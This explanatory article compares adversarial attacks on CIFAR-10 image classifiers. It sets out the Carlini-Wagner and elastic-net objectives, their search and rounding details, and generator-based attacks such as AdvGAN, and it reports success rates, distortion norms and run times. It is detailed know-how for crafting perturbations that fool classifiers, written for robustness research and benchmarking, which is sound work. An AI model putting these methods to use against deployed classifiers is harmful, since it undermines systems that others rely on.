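# How adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 are compared by success rate, distortion, confidence and run time

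## CIFAR-10, adversarial examples and the terms of the comparison

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, while a person still sees the same object. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Papers that propose new attacks normally include a table comparing them with older ones, often the Carlini-Wagner attacks (CW) of 2016-17 and the elastic-net attack (EAD), which extends CW. Some newer attacks are generator-based, meaning that a neural network produces the altered image. Many of these comparisons use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

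### The dataset

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, divides them into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap: "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2021), the dataset dates from 2009 and its original purpose was to evaluate generative models; it became a widely used classification benchmark later.

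Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attack papers usually divide by 255, which puts every value between 0 and 1. On that scale, one brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Many papers limit the change to any single value to 8/255, or about 0.031.

Experiments on small images take less computing time. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the CW attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 1,793 seconds. The same attack took 127,756 seconds, more than 35 hours, on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes that needs a larger classifier. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness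 of Neural Networks*, could try every wrong label for each image, whereas on ImageNet they sampled 100 of the 1,000 labels.

Many CIFAR-10 classifiers are also publicly available to attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides a leaderboard of defended classifiers and a library for loading them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, still runs the older CW and EAD attacks on ten of the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models.

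### Adversarial examples, targets and access

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gives it a wrong label while it still looks like the original to a person. Papers use a distance between the two images as a stand-in for this human judgement, treating each CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers. Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

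A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong label, which is easier. Rony and colleagues measured the difference using CW on a small undefended CIFAR-10 network. The mean change, as a Euclidean length, was 0.154 for untargeted attacks, 0.280 for targeted attacks averaged over all nine possible targets, and 0.391 for the hardest target for each image. The attack and the network were the same throughout, so a table that omits the choice of target leaves out a condition that can alter the mean distortion by a factor of up to two and a half.

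Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack can use the classifier's weights and gradients. The gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each of the image's 3,072 values would move a class's score, and the attack uses this to adjust the image step by step. CW and EAD work this way. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights and must either work from the classifier's outputs or attack a substitute network and hope that the resulting images also fool the original classifier.

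The scores in question are logits. A classifier for CIFAR-10 computes ten of them, one per class, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The label is the class with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability. The following made-up example uses a picture of a cat and three classes, and only the logit for "dog" changes.

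| | Cat: logit → probability | Dog: logit → probability | Ship: logit → probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 → 0.705 | 1.0 → 0.259 | −1.0 → 0.035 |
| Slightly altered | 2.0 → 0.464 | 2.1 → 0.513 | −1.0 → 0.023 |
| Altered further | 2.0 → 0.007 | 7.0 → 0.993 | −1.0 → 0.000 |

In the second row, "dog" leads by a tenth of a point, which is enough to change the label, and its probability is 51%. The label is also "dog" in the third row, where its probability is above 99%, but both rows count equally toward the success rate.

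### The smallest change and the worst error

Attacks solve one of two problems. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes the error. Szegedy and colleagues stated this version in 2013. For an image $x$, a change $\delta$ and a target label $t$, it reads:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{3072}$$

$C$ is the label the classifier gives, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. For an untargeted attack, the first condition instead requires any label except the correct one.

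A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst error within a set distance $\varepsilon$. With $L$ for the classifier's loss, which is high when the true label $y$ has a low probability, an untargeted attack of this kind solves:

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{3072}$$

Rony and colleagues point out that the fixed-budget problem is easier to solve than the minimum-norm problem. Both of its conditions concern only the change to the image, so an attack can use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and moves the result back into the allowed region if it has left. In the minimum-norm problem, one condition concerns the label the classifier assigns, and there is no simple way to move an image to the nearest point with a given label. CW and EAD therefore replace that condition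 with a penalty, and they need many more steps to find the right weight for it.

The two goals conflict. *AttackBench*, an attack benchmark by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, treats them as one problem with two objectives, a low distance and a strong error, where improving one worsens the other. In the made-up cat example, an attack that seeks the smallest change stops as soon as "dog" scores higher than "cat", so the image ends up just past the boundary between the two labels and the classifier barely favors "dog". To reach 99% confidence, the attack has to push the image further past the boundary, which normally takes a larger change.

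Results so close to the boundary are also fragile, because rounding the image to storable whole numbers can undo part of the attack. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.154, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each value by about 0.003, which is less than one brightness step. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting successes and repair any damage from rounding by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

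The choice of measure therefore matters when comparing the two families. Fixed-budget attacks may use their full distortion budget even when a smaller change would be enough, so they tend to look worse on average distance. Minimum-norm attacks tend to look worse on confidence because they are designed to stop early.

### What the tables report

Five quantities recur in the comparison tables:

- The success rate is the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the wrong label that was sought, with or without a limit on distance.
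- Norms measure the size of the change: L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 their Euclidean length, and L-infinity the largest single change.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the luminance, contrast and structure of the two images and equals 1 when they are identical.
- Adversarial confidence is the softmax probability that the classifier gives the wrong label on an adversarial example, which users of CW and EAD can raise through a setting called kappa.
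- Run time is how long the attack takes, usually in seconds, on the authors' hardware.

A different attack can come first on each of these measures. In *BOSS*, Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia (2021) reported all five for CW, EAD and their own generator-based attack, also called BOSS, on CIFAR-10. EAD and BOSS both had the highest success rate, 100%. The L2 version of CW made the smallest changes, by both L2 and L-infinity. The L-infinity version of CW was the fastest, and with kappa raised to 10 it had the highest structural similarity and the highest confidence.

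### Which classifiers the attacks face

Early attack papers used small networks with no effective defence. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier had four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and labelled 80% of validation images correctly, while the best networks of the time reached 95%. They deliberately kept it weak, copying the network from an earlier paper on defensive distillation, the defence they set out to break.

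Later papers add networks that have gone through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that became standard. At each step, it looks for the change within a fixed distortion limit that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

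Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, whereas an undefended network keeps almost no accuracy under such an attack. Defences have improved since then, but they still reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at the same limit and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under attack, in this case AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust model reached 75.28% and labelled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

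An attack that needs only a tiny change to fool an undefended network may need one several times larger to fool a defended one. Rony and colleagues ran two untargeted attacks, CW and their own minimum-norm attack, DDN, on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both succeeded on every image.

| Classifier | CW, mean L2 | DDN, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small undefended network | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| Large undefended network | 0.134 | 0.143 |
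| Mądry and colleagues' network | 0.691 | 0.673 |
| Network trained against DDN | 0.886 | 0.869 |

Within any row, the two attacks differ by less than 7%, but the change CW needs is about five times as large on Mądry and colleagues' network as on the large undefended network. If one paper reports 0.15 for its attack on an undefended network and another reports 0.67 for a different attack on a defended one, readers can tell almost nothing about which attack is better, because the classifier alone can account for the gap. Dividing each figure by a typical difficulty for its network would not show which attack is better either, because the order of the attacks can change between networks. CW needed the smaller change on the large undefended network, and DDN did on the other three.

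A limit on distance has the same problem. At an L2 limit of 0.5, CW reduced the accuracy of the large undefended network to 0.2% and that of Mądry and colleagues' network to 57.1%. A 99% success rate within that limit could therefore be excellent or ordinary, depending on which network was attacked.

Testing every attack on the same classifier removes this difficulty but leaves a smaller one, because attacks can become overfitted to that classifier. Croce and colleagues warned that this may have happened to some L-infinity attacks, since new ones were commonly tested on just two public defended models per dataset. Cinà and colleagues use five CIFAR-10 classifiers, one undefended and four with different defences. They also list other reasons why figures from separate papers are not directly comparable, including different measures of success, different computing budgets and different implementations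 of nominally the same attack.

Recent papers set different limits for different classifiers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows attacks to change 5 or 10 pixels on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 20 on defended ones. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses L1 limits of 2 and 4 on undefended models and goes up to 12 on two of the defended ones. It does not compare defended models with one another at limits other than its reference limit.

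## How the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks work

CW and EAD replace the label condition of the minimum-norm problem with a penalty, which is a loss that falls gradually as the image approaches the target label. The label itself has no slope for a gradient-based optimiser to follow, because it stays the same until the image crosses a boundary and then switches at once.

### The CW-L2 objective

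For an image $x$, a change $\delta$ and a target label $t$, the L2 version of CW solves:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{3072}$$

$$f(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'), \; -\kappa \right)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the loss $f$ relative to the squared distance. Kappa is the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the highest other logit, and its default is zero. With that default, $f$ is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit, or zero if it doesn't.

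In the made-up cat example, with "dog" as the target, the original image has logits of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", so $f$ is 1.0. When the logit for "dog" reaches 2.1, $f$ is zero, and it is still zero when that logit reaches 7.0. Only the distance term still matters there, and it pulls the image back towards the boundary.

For an untargeted attack, $f$ is instead the logit of the true label $y$ minus the highest other logit, again with a floor of $-\kappa$.

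### Why the loss uses logits

The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues already combined a distance with a loss, but it used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a label's probability. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 random instances. They reported the results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. Four of the seven performed as follows with randomly chosen targets.

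| Loss | Success rate | Mean L2 of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between logits (the one CW uses) | 100% | 3.47 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |

The 3.22 in the third row is not an improvement on 3.47, because it leaves out the 56% of attempts that failed.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that $c$ stays fixed during a run, so the loss and the distance need to stay in proportion throughout. Logits come close to this because the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Softmax turns that nearly straight line into an S-shaped curve. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. With two classes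 and the target's logit ten points behind, the probability and the slope are both about 0.000045. When the two classes tie, the slope is 0.25, more than 5,000 times as steep. A value of $c$ large enough to start changing the image is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the attack takes the quickest route to the target label regardless of distance. For the loss in the last row of the table, the average $c$ was a million.

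Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, and report an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. This fits untargeted attacks, which raise the cross-entropy of the true label. The derivative with respect to that label's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the label's predicted probability, so it is almost zero when $p_y$ is close to 1. Rony and colleagues describe the same difficulty. The cross-entropy starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size. It also has no upper bound, so it can outweigh the distance term.

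The explanation fits targeted attacks less well. These lower the cross-entropy of the target label, whose derivative with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$. This derivative is close to −1 at the start, so the attack can change the image without a very large $c$. That is probably why cross-entropy succeeded every time in the table, while the losses built on raw probabilities often failed. Its weakness in a targeted attack is that it never reaches zero, so it keeps falling as the target's probability rises, even after the label has changed. Carlini (2022) also acknowledges, in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, that two equations in the original list of losses are wrong, though only by constants, and that the final attack does not use them.

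### Keeping pixel values valid

CW keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 with a change of variables. Instead of $\delta_i$, the optimiser adjusts a new number $w_i$, and the pixel value follows from it:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1 for any input, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. A $w_i$ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, 1 gives 0.88, and 5 gives 0.99995. The optimiser can therefore change $w_i$ freely without producing an invalid image.

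Carlini and Wagner tested the tanh method against two simpler ones. One clips the image back into range after every step. They warn that this can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because clipping changes the image without adjusting the momentum. The other clips inside the objective, where a value well past 1 has a gradient of zero, so the gradient does not push it back into range. With the logit loss and random targets on MNIST, tanh gave a mean L2 of 3.47, which was clearly better than the 4.11 from clipping inside the objective but no better than the 3.41 from clipping after each step.

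The change of variables also means that the same step in $w$ moves a very dark or very bright pixel much less than a grey one. For a pixel value $v$, the slope with respect to $w$ is $2v(1-v)$, which is 0.5 at mid-grey and 0.02 at 0.99.

CW then minimises the objective with Adam, an optimiser that sets the size of each step using running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient. Carlini and Wagner found that ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, reached equally good solutions but took substantially longer. The version of CW-L2 in the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) instead uses gradient descent with a line search, which tries doubling and halving the step.

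Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local optimum. To address this, Carlini and Wagner suggest running it several times from random points near the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

### The binary search over c

If $c$ is too small, the distance dominates and the image keeps its original label, while too large a $c$ makes the loss dominate and changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with growing distortion. They recommend the smallest $c$ that succeeds. For 70% of images, this choice gave a distance within 5% of the best that any $c$ gave, and for 98% it was within 30%.

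That smallest value differs greatly between images, so CW searches for $c$ separately for each one. When Rony and colleagues ran CW on MNIST, the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32). Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than undefended ones.

The published code for the L2 attack, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), starts $c$ at 0.001 and multiplies it by ten until the attack succeeds. After that, it each time tries the midpoint between the highest value that failed and the lowest that succeeded. The example below assumes that the attack succeeds on an image whenever $c$ is at least 0.3.

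| Search step | Value of c | Target label reached | Range left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | No | Above 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | No | Above 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | No | Above 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 0.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.325 | Yes | 0.1 to 0.325 |
| 7 | 0.2125 | No | 0.2125 to 0.325 |
| 8 | 0.2688 | No | 0.2688 to 0.325 |
| 9 | 0.2969 | No | 0.2969 to 0.325 |

Each row is a complete run of Adam, starting again from the original image. The code checks the image after every iteration and keeps the successful image with the smallest distance, whichever search step it came from, so a failed last run does not make the result worse.

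Nine steps give less precision for difficult images. If an image needs a $c$ of 32, the search fails at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and first succeeds at 100, which leaves only three steps to narrow the range from 10 to 100. A short search may therefore overstate the distance an attack needs on a defended network, where high values of $c$ are more common.

Later attacks are designed to avoid this slow search. Rony and colleagues' DDN sets the length of the change directly, shortening it by a small percentage when the current image already fools the classifier and lengthening it otherwise. The attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) keeps a weight on the label condition but estimates it automatically during a single optimisation.

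### Rounding to 8-bit values

Rounding to the 256 storable levels can erase a small change or enlarge it. Suppose a value starts at level 128. A change of 0.001 brings it to 128.255, which rounds back to 128. A change of 0.003 brings it to 128.765, which rounds to 129, so the change grows to 0.0039.

Earlier work could mostly ignore rounding, because an error of 0.002 has little effect on an attack that changes values by 0.1. When rounding undid an attack, Carlini and Wagner's pixel-by-pixel repair always restored it. However, the function in *l2_attack.py* returns the unrounded image, so users have to add the rounding themselves. A paper that omits this step counts some attacks as successful that would fail once the image was saved as an ordinary image file.

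### The L-infinity version

Gradient descent works poorly when the L-infinity norm replaces the squared L2 distance in the objective, because the norm's gradient acts only on the largest change. Suppose the two largest changes in an image are 0.030 and 0.029. The norm term reduces only the first, while the loss $f$, which decreases as either change grows, increases the second. After one step the first is 0.029 and the second is 0.030, and the next step reverses them. The largest change stays at 0.030, and the attack makes almost no progress.

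CW-L-infinity instead penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max\left(|\delta_i| - \tau, \; 0\right)$$

With $\tau$ at 0.025, the penalty reduces both changes in the example together. The attack starts with $\tau = 1$. No change can exceed this threshold, so the optimiser only has to reach the target label. If every change in the solution is below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and runs again. Otherwise, it stops. $\tau$ falls below 8/255, the usual limit for defended CIFAR-10 models, after 33 reductions.

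Each round starts from the previous round's solution, called a warm start, because running so many rounds from the original image would be slow. The threshold falls by only a tenth between rounds, so most changes already satisfy it and the optimiser has little left to correct. The search for $c$ is also simpler than in the L2 version, since it begins with a very low value and doubles it until the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner say the whole procedure is about as fast as the L2 attack with a single starting point.

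Changes below $\tau$ add no penalty, so the attack can alter every pixel where a small change helps at all. Its perturbations therefore tend to spread over the whole image, with a low maximum change per pixel but a larger sum of changes.

### From CW to EAD

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an L1 term to the CW-L2 objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; c \cdot f(x') + \beta \|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in [0,1]^{3072}$$

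The elastic-net attack uses the same loss $f$ as CW, including kappa. If $\beta$ is zero, the L1 term disappears and the objective is the same as that of CW-L2. The attack is named after elastic-net regularisation, a statistical technique that combines the same two penalties to select a small set of useful variables.

Changing one value by 0.1 and changing 100 values by 0.001 each both give an L1 distance of 0.1, but their squared L2 distances are 0.01 and 0.0001. The squared L2 penalty in CW-L2 therefore strongly favours spreading a change over many values, whereas the L1 term is the same in both cases. The L1 term also penalises tiny changes relatively heavily. It adds $\beta$ per unit of change, however small the change is, while the squared L2 penalty is almost zero for the first small movement of a pixel. With the L1 term, pixels that barely help the attack are therefore better left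 at their original values.

### Why tanh does not suit the L1 term

Chen and colleagues first tried to minimise the new objective as CW does, with the tanh variables and Adam. On MNIST with random targets, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.001 lowered the mean L1 distortion only from 22.46 to 22.42, and raising it to 0.01 lowered it only to 22.27. Other optimisers gave similar results.

The difficulty comes from the absolute value. The function $|\delta_i|$ has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. The L1 term should keep the changes to unimportant pixels at exactly zero, but an ordinary gradient step almost never lands there. It overshoots, and the next step crosses back, so the pixel ends up near its original value without returning to it. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the tanh approach being inefficient on problems of this kind. They add that the standard remedy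 can't be used with tanh, because the L1 term would then contain a tanh as well.

### The shrinkage-thresholding step

That remedy is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), and EAD applies it to the pixel values themselves. Each iteration has two parts. The attack first takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, $g(x') = c \cdot f(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2$, which is the whole CW-L2 objective. With a step size $\alpha$, this proposes a value $v_i$ for each pixel value. The attack then deals with the L1 term separately, by looking for the value $z$ that solves a small problem:

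$$\min_{0 \le z \le 1} \; \tfrac{1}{2}(z - v_i)^2 + \beta\,|z - x_i|$$

The first term keeps $z$ near the proposal and the second pulls it towards the original value $x_i$. If $z$ is above $x_i$, the derivative is $z - v_i + \beta$, which is zero at $z = v_i - \beta$. That solution lies above $x_i$ only if the proposal exceeds the original by more than $\beta$. The same reasoning applies below $x_i$ with the signs reversed. In between, the minimum is at the corner, where $z$ equals $x_i$. The complete rule is:

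$$S_\beta(v_i) = \begin{cases} \min(v_i - \beta,\; 1) & \text{if } v_i - x_i > \beta \\ x_i & \text{if } |v_i - x_i| \le \beta \\ \max(v_i + \beta,\; 0) & \text{if } v_i - x_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

The limits of 0 and 1 in the formula also keep the pixel valid, so EAD does not need tanh for that purpose either.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.5 and $\beta = 0.001$. If the gradient step changes it to 0.5004, the difference of 0.0004 is smaller than $\beta$, so the attack resets the value to exactly 0.5. If the difference is larger than $\beta$, the attack moves the value back toward 0.5 by 0.001, so 0.52 becomes 0.519 and 0.47 becomes 0.471. Over many iterations, the perturbation concentrates on pixels where the loss gradient is large enough to overcome this shrinkage.

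The gradient of $g$ needed to keep a pixel changed depends on the step size $\alpha$ as well as on $\beta$. Standard ISTA shrinks each change by $\alpha\beta$, which would be 0.00001 with EAD's initial step size of 0.01 and $\beta$ of 0.001. Chen and colleagues' formula and the code in Torchattacks, a library of attacks, shrink it by $\beta$ itself. A changed pixel then settles only where the gradient of $g$ has size $\beta/\alpha$. EAD therefore behaves as if the weight on the L1 term were 0.1 instead of 0.001, and this effective weight rises further as the step size falls during the run.

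This complicates the comparison with tanh, which applied $\beta$ at its nominal value. At a nominal $\beta$ of 0.01, the mean L1 on MNIST was 22.27 with tanh and 13.56 with shrinkage. But EAD has an effective weight of about 0.01 when its nominal $\beta$ is 0.0001, and its mean L1 at that setting was 20.98. On that basis, much of the apparent failure of tanh comes from a weaker penalty. The argument about the corner still holds, since only the shrinkage step returns pixels exactly to their original values.

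EAD uses FISTA, a faster version of the algorithm that adds momentum. After iteration $k$, it continues past the new image by a fraction $k/(k+3)$ of the last step and computes the next gradient at that point. It searches for $c$ in the same way as CW.

### Two rules for choosing the final image

A run of EAD produces many images that the classifier assigns the target label, and Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing among them. The elastic-net (EN) rule picks the image with the smallest $\beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$, and the L1 rule picks the one with the smallest $\|\delta\|_1$.

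The elastic-net (EN) and L1 decision rules can pick different images from the same run. Suppose one candidate has an L1 of 8 and an L2 of 0.5, and another has an L1 of 6 and an L2 of 0.6. With $\beta = 0.001$, their elastic-net values are 0.008 + 0.25 = 0.258 and 0.006 + 0.36 = 0.366, so the EN rule picks the first candidate and the L1 rule picks the second. The L1 term adds only 0.008 and 0.006 to these sums, so at this $\beta$ the EN rule nearly amounts to choosing the smallest L2. In the experiments, the L1 rule gave a smaller L1 but a larger L2 and L-infinity on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

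Chen and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.001$ because it reduced L1 considerably while keeping the other two norms comparable to those without the L1 term. On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ to 0.05 could increase L1, which they attributed to excessive shrinking. Foolbox, another library of attacks, uses the EN rule with a default $\beta$ of 0.01, ten times the value in the original experiments. If a paper reports results for "EAD" without stating the rule and the value of $\beta$, readers can't tell which norm the attack was mainly meant to reduce.

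### Default settings and the number of gradients

Both attacks compute one gradient through the classifier per iteration and repeat all the iterations at each search step over $c$. The number of gradient computations for one image and one target is therefore the number of iterations times the number of search steps. Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations when they compared losses. The published code and later replications use nine search steps, and Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of iterations for both CW and EAD.

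| Settings | Attack | Search steps | Iterations per step | Gradients per image and target, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses | CW-L2 | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| *l2_attack.py*, default | CW-L2 | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Foolbox, default | CW-L2 and EAD | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | CW-L2 and EAD | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Torchattacks, default | EAD | 9 | 100 | 900 |

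These are upper limits, because some versions stop a search step early. With early stopping on, *l2_attack.py* checks the objective after every tenth of the iterations and ends the step if the objective has fallen by less than 0.01% since the last check. Early stopping is off by default in that file but on by default in Foolbox and Torchattacks.

Trying all nine wrong labels for a CIFAR-10 image raises the maximum to 810,000 gradients with the defaults in *l2_attack.py*. Processing many images at once on a graphics card reduces the run time but does not change the number of gradients per image.

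EAD, as Torchattacks implements it, also needs more computation per iteration than CW. CW uses one forward pass to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient. EAD adds a second forward pass to check the label after the shrinkage step changes the image. Over 9,000 iterations, CW makes 18,000 passes through the classifier and EAD makes 27,000.

Most of the original 10,000 iterations bring little benefit. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, and ran the rest for completeness. The shorter runs in Chen and colleagues' experiments are therefore unlikely to have weakened CW much on typical images. No comparable figure supports the 100 iterations in Torchattacks. Carlini (2016) describes every setting in the published code as a trade-off between strength and speed. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016),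 in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, mention that fixing $c$ and skipping the search takes less computation. They also warn that a classifier can look robust simply because the attack implementation was weak, and ask researchers to report the software version and every setting.

In 2022, Carlini said the attack had been too complicated. Its refinements, including Adam, the long search over $c$ and the tanh variables, had each improved the results by about 5%. Plain gradient descent without them still gave a usable attack. PGD takes this approach, and Carlini considers it the better design because it is simpler.

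## How generator-based attacks work

CW and EAD adjust the 3,072 values of an image directly. In a generator-based attack, a second neural network, the generator, outputs those values or the change to them. Two quite different designs share the name:

- In the trained-once design, the attacker trains the generator on many images. After that, a single forward pass produces the perturbation for any new image. AdvGAN and AI-GAN work this way.
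- In the per-image design, the attacker fits a new generator to every image. BOSS works this way.

A per-image generator resembles CW more than AdvGAN because it runs an iterative search for each image and needs the classifier's gradients throughout. A generator that is trained once needs the gradients only during training, so most of its computation happens before the first attack.

### AdvGAN

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) bases AdvGAN on the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real or generated. The discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

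AdvGAN's generator $G$ takes an original image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The altered image $x + G(x)$ then goes to the discriminator $D$ and to the attacked classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Training combines three losses, each averaged over the training images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\left(1 - D(x + G(x))\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+G(x)) - Z_t(x+G(x)),\; 0\right)$$

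$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\left(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - b\right)$$

The GAN loss is lower when the discriminator classifies the generated images as real. The attack loss is the logit gap from CW, with kappa set to zero. The hinge loss is zero while the L2 length of the perturbation stays below a chosen bound $b$, and grows with the length above that. The generator minimises the weighted sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$, while the discriminator maximises the GAN loss. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms in the GAN loss with squared errors, which made training more stable.

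AdvGAN uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all images, whereas CW uses a separate $c$ for each, and one set of generator weights produces all the perturbations. Making a perturbation shorter than $b$ also does not reduce the hinge loss. AdvGAN is therefore closer to a fixed-budget attack than to a minimum-norm one.

The hinge loss is a penalty, so it does not guarantee that every perturbation stays within the bound. It also penalizes the L2 norm, whereas the reported CIFAR-10 results use an L-infinity limit of 8 brightness steps, or 8/255. The paper does not explain how the generator meets that limit, but one way would be to clip its output.

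On MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the attack's success rate was 98.3% with the full objective, 91.1% without the GAN loss, and 86.2% with a plain L2 penalty in place of both the GAN and hinge losses. The GAN loss therefore helped the attack succeed, although its purpose is to make the images look real.

### AdvGAN's results on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues call AdvGAN's main setting "semi-whitebox". The attacker needs the classifier's weights to train the generator but not to produce perturbations afterwards.

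They also tested a black-box version. The attacker first trains a substitute network to imitate the classifier's outputs (distillation), then trains the generator against the substitute. In static distillation, the substitute learns from ordinary images only. In dynamic distillation, training alternates between the two networks. The generator learns to fool the current substitute, and the attacker then queries the real classifier on the generated images and uses its outputs to correct the substitute.

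Xiao and colleagues report these success rates on two undefended networks:

| Setting | ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-whitebox | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Black-box, dynamic distillation | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Black-box, static distillation | 10.3% | 13.3% |

The last two rows differ because a substitute trained only on ordinary images may be wrong about altered ones, and the generator then learns to exploit errors that the real classifier does not make.

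### AI-GAN

AdvGAN's generator receives an image but no target label, so each generator is trained for one fixed target, and covering all ten CIFAR-10 labels takes ten generators. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the generator the target label $t$ as a second input and draws it at random during training, so a single generator covers every target.

AI-GAN's discriminator has two branches. One separates real images from perturbed ones. The other is a small classifier, trained adversarially to give the correct class label even for perturbed images. These images come from the generator and from a separate attacker that perturbs real images during training.

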